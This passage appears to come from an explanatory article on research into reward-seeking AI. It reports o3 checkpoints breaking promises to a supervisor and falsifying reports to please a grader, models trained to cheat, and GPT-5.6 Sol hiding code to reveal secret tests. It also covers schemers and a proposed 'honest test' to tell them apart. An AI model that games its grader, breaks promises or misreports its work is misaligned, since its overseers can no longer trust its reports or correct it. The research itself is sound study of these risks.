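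They then applied the method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents set two of those rivals against each other, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

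In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken: grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. So the late checkpoint broke most of its promises when it had learned that its developers wanted honesty and its grader did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

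Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b after such training, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This fits the idea that flawed rewards favour reward-seeking, though the size of the effect depends on the model.

These results are hard to explain if the late o3 checkpoint pursued what its developers intended, or had learned only a few fixed tricks for passing tests. A fixed trick would not change when the model read new documents. But the models did not always recall both sides of a conflict. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's preference for double ones, so it never had to choose between them. The findings also apply mainly to coding tasks and to checkpoints that had not gone through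 safety training.

For newer models, Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from other organisations. Anthropic found signs of awareness of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

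Activations that represent a grader show only that the model has information about it, which is compatible with intended goals, reward-seeking or scheming. The experiment on Claude Fable 5 shows that the representation affects behaviour. Cheating shows that a model does things its developers did not intend, but it could come from a collection of learned tricks rather than a general goal.

None of this evidence separates reward-seekers from schemers. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both do what they believe the grader rewards. The rise during o3's training also doesn't show a preference for simplicity, since nobody measured how complex the competing goals were. The grader's mistakes could have made reward-seeking earn more reward, or further training could have improved the model's understanding of its grader.

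Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" that could distinguish some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. A schemer should decline, because accepting would end its chance of gaining influence later. The test only works if the model believes the offer, and it may have good reason to suspect a trap. If developers trained models not to accept, they could teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers, or select for schemers that had declined from the start.
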